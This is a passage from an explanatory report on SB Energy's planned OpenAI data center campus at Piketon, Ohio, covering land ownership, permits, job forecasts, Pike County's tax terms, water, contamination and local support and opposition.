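SoftBank has added only modestly to its OpenAI risk so far, though. The $500 million it put into SB Energy in January is less than 1 percent of what it has invested in OpenAI. The risk could grow as construction starts. Even if lenders cover 85 percent of the planned data center spending, SB Energy could be about $15 billion short. If SoftBank borrowed that amount to fill the gap, its loan-to-value ratio would rise to about 20 percent at August's values, and much more of its money would depend on the same tenant.

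## What has been permitted and built, and what has the county been promised?

By late November 2026, SB Energy had cleared some ground for the campus but was still waiting for its main federal permit, which would cover only two buildings. Most of the campus would stand on private farmland beside the Portsmouth site, although officials held the March groundbreaking on federal land. Pike County has negotiated payments of roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, but the terms are not yet binding, and most of the money depends on how many buildings SB Energy completes.

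### Whose land is it?

In March, the Department of Energy said the data center would be on its own land at Piketon, and early reports, including one from WYSU, a public radio station in Youngstown, repeated this. On 28 May, SB Energy's *Application for Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026) described a 10-gigawatt complex on private land. WOUB, a public broadcaster in Athens, Ohio, asked whether the company was planning two complexes. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the two properties would total 10 gigawatts and that the company had not yet settled the layout.

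By November, Pike County was handing out a map that showed only two of the 17 data centers on federal property. WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) places one, a smaller building, inside Perimeter Road, which encloses the old plant, and the other on the east side of the federal property. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, reports that SB Energy's S-1 also puts a substantial majority of the buildings outside the department's land. OpenAI is therefore right to describe the site as a mix of private land and cleaned-up federal land, and the March accounts are out of date.

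The acreage is less certain because the Permitting Dashboard, the federal government's public permit tracker, lists a smaller figure in *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) than SB Energy gave in its notice to the same program.

| Source | Owner of the land | Acres | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy lease | Federal | 189 | AI data centers and supporting structures |
| SB Energy's state application, 28 May | Private | 1,016 | Data centers and gas plants |
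| SB Energy's federal notice, mid-2026 | Private | 2,700 | Data centers and gas plants |
| Permitting Dashboard, November | Private | 1,300 | Two data center buildings |

The figures most likely differ because each document covers the land relevant to one application at one time. None of the figures is a final boundary for the campus.

SB Energy may not own much of the private land yet. Its federal notice refers to "SB Energy-owned private lands", but Forster reports that in the state application, filed at about the same time, the company had only options to purchase. An option gives a buyer the right, but not the obligation, to purchase on agreed terms for a limited period. Three companies, Woodburn Heights, Green Eyes and Roe Farms, owned most of the parcels, which are mainly farmland north and east of the old plant. SB Energy could have bought some of them since June.

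The Department of Energy has leased its 189 acres to an SB Energy affiliate, and there is no sign that it has transferred ownership of any land to the company. The department exempted the lease from further environmental review in November 2025 and did the same for the tenant's site study in April 2026. Neither exemption covers construction of a data center.

The federal share could still grow. In April, Jud Lilly, the department's acting site lead, told the PORTS SSAB, a citizens' advisory board, that the company was interested in "coming in behind us" as cleanup crews finished particular areas, according to the board's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026). The board favors faster reuse and, in its *Recommendation 26-01* (2026), asked for "expedited property transfer or lease" and for federal money to help four counties plan for the growth.

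### The permits for the data center

The US Army Corps of Engineers decides whether a developer may fill streams and wetlands that fall under the Clean Water Act. On 27 May, SB Energy applied to the Corps for an individual permit, which is for projects that would do too much damage to qualify for a standard permit. The application triggers a federal environmental review and a consultation with the Fish and Wildlife Service about protected species. SB Energy said one such species, the northern long-eared bat, might live on the land. These bats roost in trees in summer, so developers often have to limit when they cut trees down.

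Before the Corps can issue the permit, Ohio must separately certify that the work would meet its water quality standards, or waive its right to do so. SB Energy applied to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) for this certification on 28 May. The land drains toward Big Beaver Creek and the Scioto River.

SB Energy gave the state two possible layouts. One has clusters of smaller buildings and would avoid the streams and wetlands. The other has fewer clusters of much larger buildings and would do the most damage to them. Forster reports that SB Energy preferred neither and planned to develop a final layout during permitting. The Corps can generally approve only the least damaging practical option, so if the final layout damages streams or wetlands, SB Energy would have to show why it could not build the one that avoids them.

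#### What FAST-41 does

In June the project came under FAST-41, a 2015 federal program that coordinates permits for large infrastructure projects. Agencies agree on a timetable and publish it, so the developer and the public can see which review is late. The program does not guarantee a permit, and agencies must still apply the same environmental laws. According to the Permitting Council, this was the first project it had listed in its high-performance computing category.

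SB Energy asked for help only with the Corps permit and related approvals on private land. It requested no help with Department of Energy permits "at this time", so the published timetable omits any approvals the two buildings on federal land may need.

By late November, agencies had completed two of the four reviews on the timetable. The remaining two are presumably the Corps's environmental assessment and its permit decision, because the Permitting Council's director gave the Corps more time for both on 28 September. The Permitting Dashboard now lists 29 January 2027 as the estimated completion date for all the reviews. An environmental assessment is the shorter form of federal environmental review. If the Corps found significant effects, it would normally have to prepare a full environmental impact statement, which can take a year or more.

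A permit in January would still leave most of the campus unpermitted, because the timetable covers only two buildings. If they are average-sized for the campus, they would hold computers drawing about 940 megawatts, roughly what OpenAI expects in 2028. Salley found broader Ohio EPA filings from September and October for six data center buildings near Bobo Road, a computing site along Dutch Run Road and a 33-mile gas pipeline.

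Permitting in stages is normal for a campus that will take six years to build, and it lets construction of the first buildings start sooner. The drawback is that no public federal review has yet examined the combined effect of all 17 buildings. The state is also considering the gas plants and AEP's transmission lines in separate cases.

### What is on the ground

Satellite images taken between 27 October and 10 November show cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SB Energy still listed the campus as not under construction on 19 November, so it evidently does not count the clearing as construction.

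Salley reports that Ohio EPA has approved a stormwater authorization for construction. Such permits generally allow developers to clear and grade land, which would be consistent with the images, if they keep muddy runoff out of streams. The permits do not allow developers to fill federally protected wetlands.

The location of the first buildings may also have changed. In March, the Department of Energy expected the initial phase to go on the 189 federal acres, but the two buildings the Corps is now reviewing are on private land. If these are the first two, SB Energy has started on land beside the Portsmouth site, where it does not have to wait for the cleanup.

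The terms Pike County released in November still listed 2026 as the expected start of construction. SB Energy could meet that date by pouring foundations in December on ground that needs no Corps permit. Otherwise construction will start in 2027, and SB Energy will have 11 to 23 months from the estimated permit date to deliver the first capacity in 2028.

### How many jobs?

OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs during the six-year buildout and 2,500 long-term operating jobs. Neither OpenAI nor SB Energy appears to have published the calculations behind these forecasts.

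The forecast for construction jobs rose from more than 10,000 in March to OpenAI's 35,000 in August. The March figure, from a Department of Energy fact sheet, covered four years and included work on the gas plants, the pipeline and the power lines as well as the data center. The department also expected more than 2,000 permanent jobs. The campus did not grow between March and August, so the two construction figures probably count different things. The department may have meant the number of workers at the busiest time, while OpenAI may have added up every job over six years. If each of the 35,000 jobs lasted one year, an average of about 5,800 people would be working on the campus at any time.

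Local officials have been preparing for many more than that. John Oberle of Ice Miller, the law firm representing the county, spoke in November of "25 to 30,000 construction workers in this community". In April, Greg Simonton of the Department of Energy told the advisory board that the enrichment plant had about 22,000 workers in 1954 and that projections for the new development ran up to 50 percent higher, or about 33,000 people. The county's population is about 27,000. The area would need far more housing, road capacity and medical care for 33,000 workers than for 6,000, and the companies could settle which figure is right by publishing the workforce they expect each year.

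The operating jobs average about 147 per building. SB Energy told the county that the jobs would pay an average of about $110,000 a year, for a total payroll of $275 million. That would be a large addition to a rural economy, though it isn't clear how many of the jobs would go to current residents.

OpenAI reports that the campus has signed a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions. This is firmer than a forecast, but OpenAI describes it only as a commitment "to the project being built" and does not mention wages or a minimum share of local workers. OpenAI and SB Energy say they will "work to prioritize" local people, a promise that is hard to enforce.

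Some recruitment has begun. A recruitment and career center opened on 20 May, according to the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), which promotes new business at the Portsmouth site. A workforce development board runs the center and provides most of its funding. The center also serves other employers in and around the site.

### The $80 million for the community

SB Energy has promised $40 million for local needs as part of a community benefits agreement. OpenAI has pledged another $40 million to create a local grant fund guided by residents' priorities. It also plans an "Ohio Community Compact" that would turn its general principles into specific public measures, but the compact had not yet been written as of August.

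OpenAI values the benefits to Pike County and Ohio at more than $160 million. About half of that is $100 in credit for Codex, its own software tool, for each of roughly 844,000 eligible students statewide. The credits may be useful to students, but they cost OpenAI less than their list price and have little to do with a data center's effects on Pike County.

### The county's tax terms

The largest promised sums are in the term sheet between Pike County and SB Energy. The county began negotiating in July, and its commissioners approved the document on 18 November. Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, reports that the commissioners had never seen the full version together as a board before that meeting. The county's lawyer said at the meeting that no money would come until both sides signed a definitive agreement.

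| Payment | Total | When SB Energy would pay | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of property tax | $1.5 billion | $120 million by September 2029, plus about $5.4 million a year for each operating building | Each building is exempt from property tax for 15 years |
| Upfront capital | $300 million | $100 million at the construction financing of buildings 1, 3 and 5 | A new port authority approves a sales tax exemption for construction materials |
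| Sales tax guarantee | $1.5–2.25 billion | $5.9–8.8 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years | Not settled; depends partly on talks with the state |
| Coordination fund | Up to $6 million | $2 million within 30 days of signing, then refills | Covers local governments' documented costs |

At the commissioners' meeting, officials called this the largest community benefit package in the country. Its value depends heavily on how much SB Energy builds. Only the $120 million and the first $2 million of the coordination fund, about 3 or 4 percent of the total, would be due on fixed dates after signing. If SB Energy stopped after the nine buildings that NVIDIA has agreed to support, the payments in place of property tax would be about $850 million instead of $1.5 billion.

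Most of the money would also replace taxes that SB Energy or OpenAI might otherwise have to pay. The property tax payments average $5.9 million a year for each building over 15 years. At an ordinary property tax rate of 1.5 percent of a building's value, used here only for illustration, that would be the tax on a building worth about $390 million. SB Energy's average building in Ohio would cost about $9.2 billion. Much of that is equipment that Ohio might not tax as real estate, but if more than about 4 percent of the total cost were taxable, the ordinary bill would be higher than the agreed payment.

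The exemption for construction materials looks even more favorable to SB Energy. At Ohio's statewide sales tax rate of 5.75 percent, the company would save $300 million on its first $5.2 billion of materials. The whole campus would cost around $157 billion at its average rate. But most of the lost revenue would have gone to the state, so Pike County could still gain more than it loses.

The sales tax guarantee could matter most, because the computers cost more than the buildings, but it is also the least settled part of the deal. A 1 percent local tax on $300 billion to $400 billion of computers would raise $3 billion to $4 billion, and OpenAI would have to replace the chips several times. SB Energy may get a state exemption for data center equipment. If it does, the guarantee would preserve part of the county's share.

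The county could reasonably accept less than the full tax. A smaller payment from a finished campus is better for the county than full tax on farmland, and the first $120 million would help schools and local governments before most buildings open. Forster reports that SB Energy would be exempt from property tax on the federal land, so a payment for those two buildings could be money the county would not otherwise get. But the county has more bargaining power than a place competing for an ordinary factory. SB Energy cannot easily move the project because it has signed leases with OpenAI for this campus and arranged its power supply around Piketon.

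In August, OpenAI wrote that property tax revenue from the project would mainly support public schools. The county's terms would exempt the buildings from property tax for 15 years. The Scioto Valley and Eastern school districts would receive shares of the payments that replace the tax, and the Waverly and Western districts would each get $5 million from each installment of the upfront capital.

### Water

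OpenAI has promised closed-loop, air-cooled systems for the data center. Liquid carries heat away from the computers, fans cool the liquid with outside air, and the same liquid circulates again. A conventional cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, so it constantly needs more. Air cooling saves that water but usually uses more electricity on hot days.

OpenAI expects that once the system is full, the data center will use about as much water as an office building with the same number of people. It also says the data center will use much less than the enrichment plant did, though that plant used a lot of water because it relied on cooling towers.

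SB Energy was more guarded in its S-1, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, describing the cooling as "primarily" closed-loop and warning that the systems need "significant initial volumes of water". The companies have not said how much, and OpenAI will publish its estimate of water use only after SB Energy finalizes the design. Filling the cooling systems in 17 buildings for the first time may affect residents who share the supply more than daily use does.

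The companies are working with the Department of Energy to use the site's existing water system, and OpenAI has promised to fund new water infrastructure with local communities. OpenAI's comparison with an office building covers only the data center's water use. The gas plants could need much more if their developer chooses combined-cycle units with conventional cooling.

### Contamination and the cleanup

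SB Energy promised in March to help pay for a faster cleanup of the Portsmouth site, but neither the company nor the Department of Energy has published an amount or a schedule. The cleanup is expected to continue into the next decade. Kevin Shoemaker of SODI told the advisory board in April that the department was still managing plumes of contaminated groundwater and dealing with former landfills.

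Building mostly on private land avoids some of these problems, but people still worry about contamination. At the same April meeting, Lee Blackburn, a member of the public, called the area one of the most radioactively contaminated in America. Blackburn said studies had repeatedly found plutonium, neptunium and uranium above background levels in the community, and cited a 2024 federal analysis of readings from an air monitor across from Zahn's Corner Middle School. A reading above background shows that material is present, but people's risk depends on the dose they receive. Connecting a particular illness to the plant would take further evidence.

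Construction on this scale would move a great deal of soil, which gives residents a more immediate reason to ask whether it is contaminated. The federal lease requires an environmental assessment of the 189 acres. In its notice, SB Energy reported that it had done environmental surveys of the private land but did not specify whether they included tests for radioactive material. Publishing the results of such tests before the main excavation would answer residents' question more directly than a promise to fund cleanup next door.

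### Support and opposition

The county held a public session on the term sheet in Waverly on 24 November. About 100 people filled the room, according to WKKJ. Salley (2026) reports in *Do our lives not matter?* that residents spoke about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, water, noise and the future of their homes. Vina Colley, who has campaigned over contamination from the plant for more than 40 years, recorded the meeting.

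Oberle told them that "nothing has been decided" and acknowledged that there would be "some disruption". He also pointed to 25 open houses and more than 28,000 postcards sent to homes. Pike County has fewer people than that, so some homes must have received more than one postcard, or the mailing must have gone beyond the county. Most of this outreach came before residents could see the financial terms.

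The project also has supporters. SB Energy quotes Senator Bernie Moreno, who welcomed an "historic" development after "40 years of promises" for the Piketon site, and State Senator Shane Wilkin, who called it the most significant economic development in southern Ohio's modern history. More than 150 people attended the opening of the career center. Angel Glass, a member of the advisory board, called the growth very positive but worried that it was coming too quickly for local planning. She also found the board's own recommendation "somewhat vague".

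No published poll shows which view is more common in Pike County. People with serious complaints are more likely to attend a hearing, and a developer quotes politicians on its website because they approve. Opposition extends beyond the county. Days before the March ceremony, a group of rural Ohioans filed a petition for a statewide vote on banning very large data centers, according to Newsday (2026).
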